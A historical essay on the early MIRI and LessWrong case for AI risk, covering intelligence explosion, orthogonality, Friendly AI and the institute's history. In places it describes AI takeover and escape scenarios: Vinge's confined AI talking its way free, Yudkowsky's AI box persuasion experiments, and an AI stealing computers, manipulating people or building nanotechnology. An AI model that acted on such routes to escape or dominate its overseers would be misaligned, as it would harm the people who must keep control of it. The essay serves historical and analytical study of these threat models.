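# The Early MIRI and LessWrong Picture of AI Risk, 2000–2015: Intelligence Explosion, Orthogonality and the Optimising Agent

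## What was the early picture of AI risk?

Between 2000 and 2015, a small group of researchers argued that advanced artificial intelligence could destroy humanity. Most of them were associated with the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence or argued on LessWrong, the blog and forum that grew up around it. The institute, a non-profit founded in 2000, was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky did most to develop the case, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, gave it its best-known academic form. The researchers believed that a machine able to improve its own abilities could far surpass human intelligence in a short time, and that being intelligent would not make it care about people. They also believed that almost any goal would give it a use for the resources that keep people alive. They concluded that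 somebody had to learn how to give a machine the right goals before anybody built one that powerful.

### Good's paragraph and Vinge's essay

The oldest part of the argument comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on German codes during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good wrote that this would "unquestionably" produce an "intelligence explosion", and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make.

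Good attached the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The filmmaker James Barrat noted in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote the paragraph nearly always drop this clause. They also drop the paper's opening sentence, in which Good wrote that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good was hopeful in 1965, but in a 1998 autobiographical note that Barrat found, he suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because competition between countries would keep anyone from stopping the machines.

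Good had been thinking about the problem of goals for years. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline that Muehlhauser (2012) compiled while running the Singularity Institute, quotes Good in 1959 on the need to give machines "the aim of serving human beings". In 1970 Good explained that a power switch would be a poor safeguard because the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) sets out an earlier version of the explosion argument, with a guessed date of 1978, which ends with a single machine under the control of the United Nations. None of these remarks gives a developed reason to expect the machine's aims to go wrong. For that, Muehlhauser had to turn to fiction, such as Jack Williamson's 1947 story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots built to guard people from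 harm interfere in every part of their lives.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years. He added that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event a singularity because he thought existing models of the world would stop working once it happened. He described four possible routes to it. Computers might become intelligent, networks might "wake up", people might merge closely with their machines, or biologists might improve the brain. He thought amplifying human intelligence was probably an easier route than pure AI.

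Two of Vinge's arguments became part of the later picture. He argued that a machine that thinks much faster than people could not be confined for long. It would be like a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly than he does. Each minute of their time would give him nearly two years to think, and sooner or later he would come up with "helpful advice" that happens to set him free. Vinge also argued that competition would undermine attempts to restrict such machines. Rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less able, so rivals would prefer the version without them, and a law against such machines would only ensure that someone else got them first. He offered little beyond analogies with how people treat animals to explain what the machines would then do to people. He listed extinction as a possibility but did not say how it would happen.

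### AI in the 2000s

The AI systems of the time looked nothing like this. *Between the Booms*, by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, describes how the field lost its money and prestige when the 1980s boom in expert systems (programs that apply hand-written rules) collapsed. Attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 until about 1999. The roboticist Rodney Brooks complained that nobody talked any longer about reproducing the full range of human intelligence. The programs that worked each did one thing. IBM's Deep Blue, as AI100's *A Short History of AI* recounts, chose its chess moves by search, while speech recognisers picked likely words using statistics from large collections of text. Business software still used hand-written rules, but under other names.

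Neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strengths of connections between many simple units, were out of favour. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), who had kept working on them, recalled in *Deep learning* that the machine-learning community had largely abandoned them by the late 1990s. Interest revived from about 2006 and spread more widely after 2012, when a network named AlexNet beat every competitor in an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. For most of the period, anyone thinking about a future general AI had no general system to examine, and little in current practice suggested that such a system would be a trained neural network. In 1965, however, I. J. Good had expected "vast artificial neural circuitry".

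### Agents and goals

In place of a working example the institute's writers had a theory of what an intelligent system is. An *agent*, in the sense of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook of 1995, is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them. Even a thermostat qualifies, at the bottom of the textbook's scale. At the top sits the agent with a *utility function*, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number. For each action *a* open to it, such an agent works out the expected utility

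EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

which means that it multiplies the utility U of each outcome *o* by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the results. Then it takes the action with the highest total.

A simple example contains much of the early picture of AI risk. Suppose an agent measures the utility of an outcome by the number of paperclips in it. A plan certain to yield 100 paperclips scores 100. A plan with a one in ten chance of yielding 2,000, and otherwise none, scores 200, so the agent picks the gamble. If the gamble would also flood a town, its score would still be 200, because the utility counts only paperclips.

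The philosopher John Danaher, in *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), explains a distinction that Bostrom relied on without defining. A *final goal* is one the agent pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is one it pursues only because it serves a final goal. For the paperclip agent, making paperclips is a final goal, while getting wire and electricity is an instrumental one. "Intelligence" in these discussions meant skill at reaching goals, whatever the goals are. Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's, suggested in *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* that "efficiency" would be a better word, since "intelligence" has too many other associations.

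Bostrom, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined the last term, *superintelligence*, as an intellect that greatly outperforms the ablest people at almost everything, from original scientific work to sound judgement and dealing with others. A chess program that beats every human does not qualify, because it excels in only one field.

### Five theses and two lemmas

In May 2013 Yudkowsky compressed the whole case into a short post, MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications*. The theses are these:

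1. **Intelligence explosion:** a sufficiently smart AI could quickly make large gains in ability, reinvest them in further gains, and reach a very high level before the quick gains ran out.
2. **Orthogonality:** a powerful and rational agent can have almost any set of preferences.
3. **Convergent instrumental goals:** most final goals lead to some of the same instrumental ones, such as getting matter and energy.
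4. **Complexity of value:** no short description captures what humans want, even after they have reflected on it and removed their mistakes.
5. **Fragility of value:** a goal system that is 90 per cent right may deliver almost none of the value.

Yudkowsky stated the claim about complexity in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing. To illustrate fragility, he pointed out that someone who dials nine digits of his ten-digit phone number correctly does not reach a person who is 90 per cent similar to him. His other example was an alien species that shares nearly all human values but gets bored far less easily, and so might spend most of its computing power replaying one perfect experience with tiny variations.

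Together, the theses challenge several reasons for expecting advanced AI to be safe. Orthogonality gives a reason to doubt that a machine clever enough to outthink everyone would also be wise enough to behave well. A machine with strange goals might harm people without hating them, because it would need matter and energy for almost any project, and people are made of matter and depend on energy. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) had already dismissed the "robot rebellion" as science fiction and located the danger in indifference. Designers could try to give the machine human goals, but if those goals are complex, a short rule will miss most of them, and if they are fragile, a long rule with a gap in it may do no better. An intelligence explosion would also take away the chance to watch the machine misbehave and correct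 it along the way.

One weak point is that engineers do not choose goals at random. Orthogonality is a claim about which minds are possible, and Yudkowsky's argument from complexity was about a superintelligence with "a randomly generated utility function". Whether the argument applies to machines that people design with care depends on the two lemmas (intermediate results), and MIRI wrote only that the theses "seem to imply" them.

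MIRI's lemma on *indirect normativity* (Bostrom's term) was that programming a self-improving AI with a list of good-sounding aims will end badly. An AI told to make people happy, for example, would turn their pleasure centres up to maximum. MIRI argued that any such list will be incomplete, given the complexity of value, and that an incomplete list can lose nearly everything, given the fragility of value. It proposed giving the AI a procedure for finding out what is good. The AI would study how human beings make decisions and work out what they would want if they knew everything it knew and understood their own thinking. The character of the programmers would also matter less. If two projects both carried out the procedure correctly, the results might be about equally good even if one project's researchers were 20 per cent kinder.

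The other lemma is called *large bounded extra difficulty of Friendliness*. "Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose goals reliably make it benefit humans, even after it has rewritten itself. The difficulty is bounded because orthogonality allows almost any goals, including good ones. It is large because the goals have to remain unchanged through a billion successive self-modifications (the post's figure). If each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the goals, the chance that they survive a billion rewrites is about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. Even at one in a billion per rewrite, they survive only about 37 per cent of the time.

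A clever enough AI might preserve its goals without help when it rewrites itself. Yudkowsky and colleagues compared it to Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people. An agent that can foresee the effects of a rewrite has the same sort of reason to reject one that would change its goals. But MIRI worried that the explosion might begin with something much cruder, such as a program that alters itself by trial and error and cannot foresee how the changes will affect its goals. A careful project would then have to build a better AI than the minimum needed to set off an explosion, which would take longer.

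The post draws two strategic conclusions from the lemmas. The first is to begin foundational research early, because basic research is slow and nobody could say how to achieve indirect normativity or stable self-improvement, even with infinite computing power. The second is that a project meeting a very high standard of Friendly AI work must have some advantage over careless competitors, which will be faster by default. MIRI thought this advantage might come less from giant supercomputers than from gathering the smartest researchers. Vinge's point about competition applies here too, and it helps explain why MIRI put its effort into research. Stopping malicious developers seemed secondary when no one knew how to build a self-modifying AI with known, stable preferences. The second conclusion also depends heavily on the intelligence explosion, because if many projects advanced slowly side by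 side, it would matter much less which of them was in front.

### Late names and open disagreements

The tidy 2013 post is a little misleading, because its names for these ideas were recent. The institute's 2010 paper contains most of the same ideas but doesn't use the name "orthogonality thesis". Bostrom introduced that name in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he proposed that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. He also named the instrumental convergence thesis there, for an idea that the AI researcher Steve Omohundro had put forward in 2008. People had been arguing about AI risk on LessWrong and elsewhere for years without these terms.

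They also disagreed with one another. In his answer to Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), Bostrom described a "seed AI" that rewrites itself into a superintelligence within weeks or hours, but he presented this as one type of scenario and allowed that the transition might instead be gradual and involve many participants. Yudkowsky was far more committed to the idea of an intelligence explosion, yet his *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which begins from Good's paragraph, treats the returns on self-improvement as an open problem. The economist Robin Hanson, who had shared a blog with Yudkowsky, doubted that general intelligence existed as something a machine could acquire. Yudkowsky and colleagues said they were not very confident that human-level AI would arrive in the next few decades, and asked only that safety plans allow for the possibility.

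By 2015 MIRI no longer used the intelligence explosion as a premise. Its *Four Background Claims* are that humans have a general ability to solve problems, that machines could come to have far more of it, that such machines would shape the future, and that they would not be beneficial by default. Self-improvement appears in a list of ways a machine might get ahead, alongside copying itself, acquiring hardware and manipulating people. Of the steps in this argument, MIRI said it was least sure whether an AI could gain a decisive technological or strategic advantage over everyone else, though it still expected the answer to be "a clear 'yes'".

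## How did the Singularity Institute come to see AI as a danger?

The Singularity Institute set out to build superintelligence as soon as it could. MIRI records on its history page that Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Over the next three years, he came to realise that giving such an AI human values would be a problem. MIRI now wants AI development to stop altogether.

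Yudkowsky had been urging people to reach the Singularity quickly since his teens. At seventeen, he announced two essays to the Extropians mailing list (*Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*, Yudkowsky, 1996), whose members hoped that technology would free people from ageing, death and the limits of the human brain. The first essay's "Interim Meaning of Life" was "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

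*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), which dates from the first day of 2000 at the latest, proposed that volunteers write the core of a seed AI as open-source software, that an industry grow up around it by selling tools to programmers, and that a non-profit "Singularity Institute" raise the money. Yudkowsky set the target date at 2010, though he thought 2005 would be better, and he was prepared to move the project to Australia or China if American regulation got in the way. He was in a hurry because he feared nanotechnology, meaning machines that could build things (and weapons) atom by atom, which he considered the technology most likely to wipe out humanity. He was therefore worried about human extinction before he worried about AI, and he wanted to build a superintelligence because it would be powerful enough to prevent extinction.

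That May, Yudkowsky (2000) presented a design for a seed AI in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, writing that "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." Because of the design, he came to think that building the AI would take fewer people than he had expected. After the founders set up the institute in July, he dropped the plan for an open-source industry in favour of a small private team.

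### Why speed seemed safe

Yudkowsky believed that a mind much smarter than ours would work out what is truly right and then do it. He gave his reasoning in *Re: Singularity-worship*, a post to the list in December 1996. A "Power" (his word for a superintelligence) would question all its goals, including any that people had built in, and would look for the meaning of life. If it found one, the Power would be ethical. Fixed rules like Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics might therefore backfire by getting in the way. Yudkowsky (1999) wrote in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* that humanity's role was to become or create its own successors.

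Bostrom (1998), who was on the same list, called the argument unsound in *Re: Singularity: Individual, Borg, Death?*. Two days later, Yudkowsky (1998) quoted more of their exchange in a reply. Yudkowsky had written that if the new minds were not bound by morality, "we have a REAL problem". Bostrom agreed that this would be a problem and pointed out that some very intelligent humans are also very wicked. He saw no reason why wickedness should become impossible above some threshold of intelligence. This is close to the orthogonality thesis he named fourteen years later.

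Yudkowsky had an argument that was meant to work even if he was unsure about morality. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, reconstructed it in order to take it apart. Let *p* be the probability that life has a meaning, in the sense that some things are objectively right, and let *G* be the expected gain from building a superintelligence if it does. If life has no meaning, he had reasoned, no outcome is better than any other, so nobody gains or loses by building one. The expected gain is

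*p* × *G* + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *pG*,

which is positive however small *p* is, as long as *G* is positive.

The argument goes wrong by assigning a value of zero to the case where there is no morality to discover. People would still want to live even if no argument could oblige every possible mind to spare them. Suppose that the probability of such a morality existing, *p*, is 1 per cent and the gain if it does, *G*, is 100, but that without it a superintelligence would kill everyone, at a loss of 100. The expected value is then 1 − 99 = −98, so the argument no longer supports building the superintelligence. *G* is doubtful too, because it depends on an assumption Yudkowsky had not noticed he was making, that "should" is a force that moves any mind that understands it.

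Yudkowsky (2008) recalls in *That Tiny Note of Discord* that in 2000 he wondered whether some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. Those people would have a reason to oppose his project and support a rival one. Brian Atkins, who was paying for the institute, would presumably rather not die either, and Yudkowsky did not want to take his money under false pretences. So he began to design a fallback morality to write into the AI. He still thought he would probably never need it, but for the first time he had to work out how to put a morality into code.

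### *Creating Friendly AI*

In September 2000 Yudkowsky paused his work on the seed AI design to write up the fallback in what he expected to be a small companion paper. The following April, he told the Extropians in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (Yudkowsky, 2001) that the draft was more than twice as long as the rest of the design. The institute launched the finished version on 15 June.

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) treated benevolence as something that engineers have to design. He wrote that most forms of "unFriendly" AI would threaten human extinction. He thought the most likely future was one in which a single seed AI improves itself very fast and gains almost absolute physical power, and he argued that even someone who doubted this should plan for it. Just as a cautious bridge designer assumes that traffic will be far heavier than forecast, he argued, a cautious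 AI designer should assume that the AI will reach superintelligence in weeks or hours, that it will have its own nanotechnology, and that nobody will be able to shut it down. Under those assumptions, the designers would have to avoid every mistake that they could not undo.

Yet Yudkowsky thought that most people who feared AI feared the wrong things. He called anthropomorphic thinking "the curse of futurists", and his longest example concerns somebody who punches an AI in the nose. A human would hit back by reflex. To respond the same way, the AI would have to work out that the punch was deliberate and that the attacker wanted to hurt *it* rather than, say, its memory chips. It would also have to see that the two of them were like opponents in a game, and that people hit less often when they expect to be hit back. Evolution gave humans a shortcut past this reasoning because retaliation helped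 their ancestors. Nobody would write that shortcut into an AI by accident, and Yudkowsky said the same of selfishness, self-flattering beliefs and resentment of one's masters. He called the idea of a political rebellion by AIs absurd.

He used the same reasoning to play down the danger of concentrated power. He argued that humans abuse power because they evolved to, so a Friendly AI could hold nearly all of it safely. He thought such an AI would probably create a "Sysop", a kind of operating system for all the matter in the solar system, which would make it physically impossible to harm people without their consent and otherwise leave them free.

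Yudkowsky knew that the argument about evolution removes only some reasons for fear. A footnote describes an AI that controls a city's traffic and starts running over pedestrians to keep the cars moving. The AI bears them no ill will, but it has never occurred to it that running people over is bad. The April draft also had a section headed "Convergent subgoals", seven years before Omohundro's paper on a similar theme.

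The biggest difference from the later writing is that Yudkowsky expected the work to be easier. He divided it into *content* (getting a particular decision right), *acquisition* (enabling the AI to learn what is right) and *structure* (making it want to learn). He thought that with a good structure, mistakes in the content would be small risks, because the AI would want to find and fix them. He was also not very worried about literal-minded machines. People who decide to cross the street do not worry that they will misread their own wish and pave the street over, and he argued that a mind that generated the right wishes for itself would have no more trouble than they do. He predicted that even a very rushed project would spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on Friendliness as on the rest of the AI, so careless rivals would have no great advantage.

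By 2013 he was describing the extra difficulty of Friendliness as "large" and warning that a goal system that was 90 per cent right might be worth almost nothing. But he kept one idea from 2001, that lists of rules for an AI were useless without a theory of how it would learn and why it would want to.

### The decision to stop

Yudkowsky dated the real break to 2002. He had just drafted a paper about how evolution produced human intelligence, and he was used to thinking of the two as opposites, because evolution is blind and intelligence can look ahead. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled with some embarrassment that he then tried to write a science fiction story whose plot depended on a physical effect that made a certain outcome happen by constraining the events that led up to it. The effect had no mind and had not evolved, but like evolution and intelligence, it limited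 the future to a small part of what is possible. He called anything that does this an *optimisation process*.

The new concept of an optimisation process changed his mind because it did not imply a person. "Goal" suggests somebody who wants something and who might, on reflection, want something better. In an optimisation process, as he now pictured it, a model links actions to outcomes and a utility function ranks the outcomes. If the programmers put in a different utility function, the same process will steer the world towards different outcomes, and no part of it will search for the right function. Readers commenting on the post were already asking whether every advanced AI would fit this picture.

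Yudkowsky then re-examined his 1997 design and concluded that it would have killed everyone. It would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. Presumably a machine waiting to discover its true purpose would have stockpiled whatever might be useful, no matter what that purpose turned out to be.

This account should be treated with some caution, because Yudkowsky wrote it six years later, as a lesson for readers in how to admit a mistake, and warned that he was unsure of the order of events and even of the years. One reader who remembered the period thought that most of the change had come about a year earlier, and wrote of his relief when *Creating Friendly AI* appeared. Documents from the time partly support that reader. They confirm that Yudkowsky trusted superintelligence in 1996 and still relied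 on that trust in 1998, but they also show that by June 2001 he regarded a badly designed AI as a threat to everyone's survival. In 2002 he became certain that his own plan would have failed, and decided what to do next.

Yudkowsky decided to stop. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) described how hard it was to say "I'm not ready to write code" in a field where projects earned respect by having code, or at least by promising to start writing it as soon as they had money. He had previously argued that his project was the best bet available, but he now saw that even the best project could kill everyone if the people running it did not know enough. On his personal website, he later called everything he had written in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed a new answer to the question of what a Friendly AI should aim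 at, and by then he would have preferred to call the AI itself a "Really Powerful Optimization Process".

In the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, objected to stopping. He thought that people who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. He also expected Friendliness to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so anyone who insisted on solving it first would probably lose the race. Yudkowsky indeed had no way to make everyone else wait. Another commenter replied that there is no point in arriving first unless you know that your plan leads to a good outcome. This objection was also right, because Legg had no way to make the first powerful AI safe.

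### From mailing lists to LessWrong

The institute's first audience was a few mailing lists. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a detailed wiki chronology, the SL4 list opened in February 2000. Its name was short for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale of how startling people find ideas about the future, and its members discussed superintelligence and threats to human survival. From 2002 Yudkowsky ran five "AI box" experiments, in which he played a confined AI and tried to persuade a human gatekeeper to release it. The first three gatekeepers let him out and the last two did not. The results show that some people can be persuaded, as Vinge had predicted. Yudkowsky kept the conversations private, so the results don't show how he persuaded them.

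The institute was also trying to build AI. When it received tax-exempt status in 2001, it said in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* that it was starting to "evangelize Friendly AI" to other projects. That July it launched Flare, a programming language intended for writing a seed AI. In *Milestones for GISAI*, Yudkowsky (2001) told the SL4 mailing list that Flare was necessary, but that the first real milestones were getting the parts of the AI to work separately and then getting them to produce one "choreographed" thought together, with every step arranged in advance. The institute cancelled Flare in 2003.

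In April 2003 Yudkowsky wrote on SL4 that the institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers", and that he hoped to attract the programmers by writing a book about rationality. The idea came from his own recent experience. He had been good at finding flaws in other people's arguments, but had held on to a disastrous plan for six years because he never examined his own view as harshly as theirs. Most engineers learn of such mistakes when something breaks. If the first superintelligence might be the last thing its makers ever built, they would have to find their mistakes by thinking, so he now wanted people unusually good at noticing when they were fooling themselves.

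The book began as a blog. Robin Hanson started Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and he and Yudkowsky became its main writers, with sponsorship from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, as the encyclopedia article *Eliezer Yudkowsky* notes. Yudkowsky's posts there, later known as the Sequences, covered probability, cognitive biases, evolution, morality and AI, and he used the story of his own change of mind as one of the lessons. In February 2009 he used the posts to start LessWrong, where readers could write their own posts, and he finished the Sequences that April.

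In its review of 2009, the institute called the forum LessWrong "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" (SIAI being the institute's initials) and reported that many of its visiting fellows had first heard of the institute there. Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length fan fiction he began publishing in 2010, reached still more people, including several who became large donors.

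One hostile reader of *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* called Yudkowsky's method "misguided to the point of silliness and vague to the point of uselessness", and added that someone whose ideas are never tested can never fail a test. The insult is overdone, but the point about testing is sound. Practice in reasoning may help people catch their errors, but it gives them no independent evidence that they have caught them all. LessWrong's members had learned to think about AI from Yudkowsky's essays, so they were also poorly placed to give an independent opinion of them.

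The institute did little to reach readers through academic journals. Luke Muehlhauser, who became its executive director in November 2011, had once thought it should publish in them to look more credible. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, he said that he had changed his mind after moving to California, and that more people read Yudkowsky's posts or the drafts on Bostrom's website than read the journals.

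### California, Goertzel and a new name

The institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005, which put it much closer to wealthy people interested in technology. That winter Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, matched donations up to $100,000, and in February 2006 he joined the institute's board of advisers. He remained an important funder until 2015.

In May 2006 the institute helped launch the Singularity Summit at Stanford University. The summit ran every year until 2012 and covered robotics, regenerative medicine and brain-computer interfaces as well as AI. It gave the institute a much bigger audience, though that audience did not necessarily share its fears. The institute was still fragile. In 2009 it reported a theft of $118,803, more than the total Thiel had matched.

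The institute had not quite given up on building an AI either. Ben Goertzel, who had supplied an admiring blurb for *Creating Friendly AI*, became its director of research in 2007. The next year it gave a grant to help start OpenCog, his open-source project to build a general AI, which used software that his company Novamente had developed since 2001. Google funded eleven interns to work on OpenCog that summer. The institute was paying for code while Yudkowsky was writing posts about why he had stopped, and it was following roughly the order of work that Legg had recommended. Tyler Emerson, the executive director who had overseen the move to California, left in early 2009, the institute lost interest in OpenCog, and Goertzel stepped down in 2010.

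From 2000 to 2006, the institute's stated purpose on its tax forms was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". From 2010 it was to develop the theory of safe self-improving AI, foster a community of researchers, and improve humanity's chances of surviving future technologies. Outsiders were not yet convinced that it could do this. In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell declined to recommend it to donors. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) found the case for giving it some funding stronger than the case for giving it as much as it already had.

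During 2012 the institute gave up much of its other work. Its rationality training moved to a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality. In December Singularity University, an unrelated company that runs courses on new technologies, announced it had bought the summit. One supporter welcomed the sale because he thought the summit had always been off-topic. On 30 January 2013 the institute announced it had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and in April it said it would do less public outreach and concentrate on mathematics. Its new mission was to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, whoever creates it, though the mission's last clause still allowed MIRI to build such an intelligence itself "as necessary".

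## Why did they expect an intelligence explosion?

Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would build an even better one, but this covers only one step. The second machine might be only slightly better than the first, or might take ten times as long to produce a third. An intelligence explosion requires each improvement to lead to another that is large enough, and comes soon enough, to keep the process going. The institute's writers expected this partly because of the kind of machine they had in mind.

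### Code and brains

A *seed AI* is an early AI designed to understand and rewrite its own code until it becomes far more capable. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argued that it need not start out better than people at everything, as Good had required, since an AI could be hopeless at charming people and still be good at programming. Natural selection produced human minds without understanding anything, but Yudkowsky guessed that an intelligence explosion would take much more than an improved genetic algorithm (a program that breeds solutions by mutation and selection). He also guessed that it would take a good deal less than a sped-up John von Neumann, the mathematician he used as his example of extreme human intelligence.

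A seed AI could redesign itself in ways that people cannot. Yudkowsky described the brain as "undocumented spaghetti code" running on tiny, noisy filaments that surgeons can hardly read, let alone edit. People invented farming, science and computers with the same basic brain design, and none of these inventions gave them larger brains or faster neurons. An AI could read its own program, try out a change on a copy, and keep the change if it worked. It could also run a successful version on every computer it could get, whereas a human researcher takes decades to raise and train.

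Machines could also think much faster than brains. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second and send signals at less than a millionth of the speed of light. Yudkowsky calculated that physics allows the millionfold speed-up that Vinge had imagined. He expected adding more minds to help least, making them larger or faster to help more, and designing them better to help most, because no number of chimpanzees can do the intellectual work of a human.

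These advantages make an AI easy to change. They do not show that it would keep finding changes worth making.

### The proportionality thesis

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers named the missing premise the *proportionality thesis*, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. In *The Singularity*, a reply to his commentators, Chalmers (2012) called it the key issue.

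Suppose that the first AI is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designers and that the thesis holds. Each later AI is then 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, and after 73 generations the gain is a thousandfold. That takes 73 years at one generation a year, but about 17 months at one a week. If instead each gain is only half the previous one (10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5), the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent.

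Chalmers had little evidence for the thesis. He pointed out that a fairly small advantage in design ability let Alan Turing design a computer, when an average person would have designed nothing important. The philosopher David Thorstad replied in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that this example comes from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that returns would hold up over dozens of generations. He added that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but could not have designed a computer. Both replies seem right. The thesis makes clear what an explosion would require, but a single example from the 1930s and 1940s cannot support it.

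### Fermi's reactor

For Yudkowsky, the question was how much extra thinking an AI would gain by using its thinking to improve itself. He called this the *return on cognitive reinvestment* and explained it by comparison with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942.

When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. On average, each neutron leads to *k* neutrons in the next round. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if *k* is above 1. Fermi's team had built a stack of uranium and graphite with rods that absorbed neutrons. They raised *k* by pulling one rod out a little at a time, and at each stage the neutron count rose and then levelled off. Fermi then ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the count would keep climbing. The count doubled every two minutes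 until he shut the reactor down 28 minutes later.

At that point *k* was 1.0006. The growth was slow enough to control only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons come out late, from the decay of fission products. Counting only the *prompt* neutrons, which come out at once, *k* was 0.9946, so the reaction could grow only as the late ones came out. If *k* had been 1.0006 for prompt neutrons alone, the neutron count would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the fourteen doublings that took Fermi 28 minutes would have taken less than a second and a half.

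Yudkowsky used the reactor to separate the size of a return from the delay before it can be reinvested. He said that he was not arguing by analogy, and that uranium bricks, unlike an AI, do not try to get round the control rods. An investment that adds 0.1 per cent to an AI's ability every hour, with each gain reinvested, multiplies that ability more than 6,000-fold in a year, far more than one that multiplies it a hundredfold over the same year. For this reason he expected an AI to rewrite its software and rent (or steal) existing computers before building chip factories.

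He then described three possible outcomes:

- **Fizzle (*k* below 1).** Each further gain takes exponentially more computing power. An AI that puts an amount of work *w* into improving itself gets back only about log(*w*), and reinvesting that adds almost nothing. Engineers might manage to build a von Neumann, but a million of them would achieve little more than one, and hiring people would be cheaper.
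- **Combustion (*k* just above 1).** AI research grows the way the world economy does, with many parties contributing and none contributing more than a sliver. Growth speeds up as AIs take over more of the work, but people have some chance to react. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Robin Hanson.
- **Explosion (prompt *k* well above 1).** One AI improves itself using resources already within reach. By the time those gains run out, it is clever enough to predict how proteins fold, orders custom molecules from laboratories by email, and uses them to build its own nanotechnology.

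### Brains and chess

Yudkowsky believed in the third outcome, and his main evidence was human evolution. If each improvement in intelligence had been much harder than the last, the later stages of human evolution should have taken far longer than the earlier ones. Yet the step from *Australopithecus*, an early human relative, to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years, and the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans about 1.8 million. Brains also grew as their design improved, reaching about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so if extra thinking had stopped being worth the energy, evolution would have favoured smaller brains as their design became more efficient.

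Throughout hominid evolution, natural selection improved minds from outside, without foresight, and it did not get any better at this as hominids became more intelligent. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if the mind at each stage made the improvements itself. If each step stayed about as difficult while the mind's ability to take it kept growing, progress should accelerate.

The same fossils could also fit diminishing returns. Selection on the brain probably grew stronger as hominids came to depend more on their wits, so the last 1.8 million years may contain far more selection pressure per year than the 3.2 million before them, and each unit of it may have achieved less. Yudkowsky replied with a result from population genetics. A mutation that raises fitness by 3 per cent has about a 6 per cent chance of spreading through a population, and in a population of 100,000 it takes about 768 generations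 to spread. If the advantage is ten times smaller, the chance is ten times lower and the spread takes ten times as long. So if the benefits of each mutation had fallen steeply, brain evolution would have nearly stopped. He allowed that a tiny gain in intelligence can bring a large gain in fitness where everyone wants to mate with whoever seems slightly cleverest, but an AI doing research gets no such bonus.

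The other difficulty is that much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees may come from language, which lets billions of people pass on and accumulate knowledge. Perhaps language was a threshold that evolution could cross only once, with no second one beyond it. Yudkowsky doubted that such a young species had already passed every important threshold, since people still cannot rewrite their own brains or expand onto new hardware. His argument is a reason to think more gains are possible, but it gives little evidence of their size. Fossils don't provide that evidence either, because they stop at the human level.

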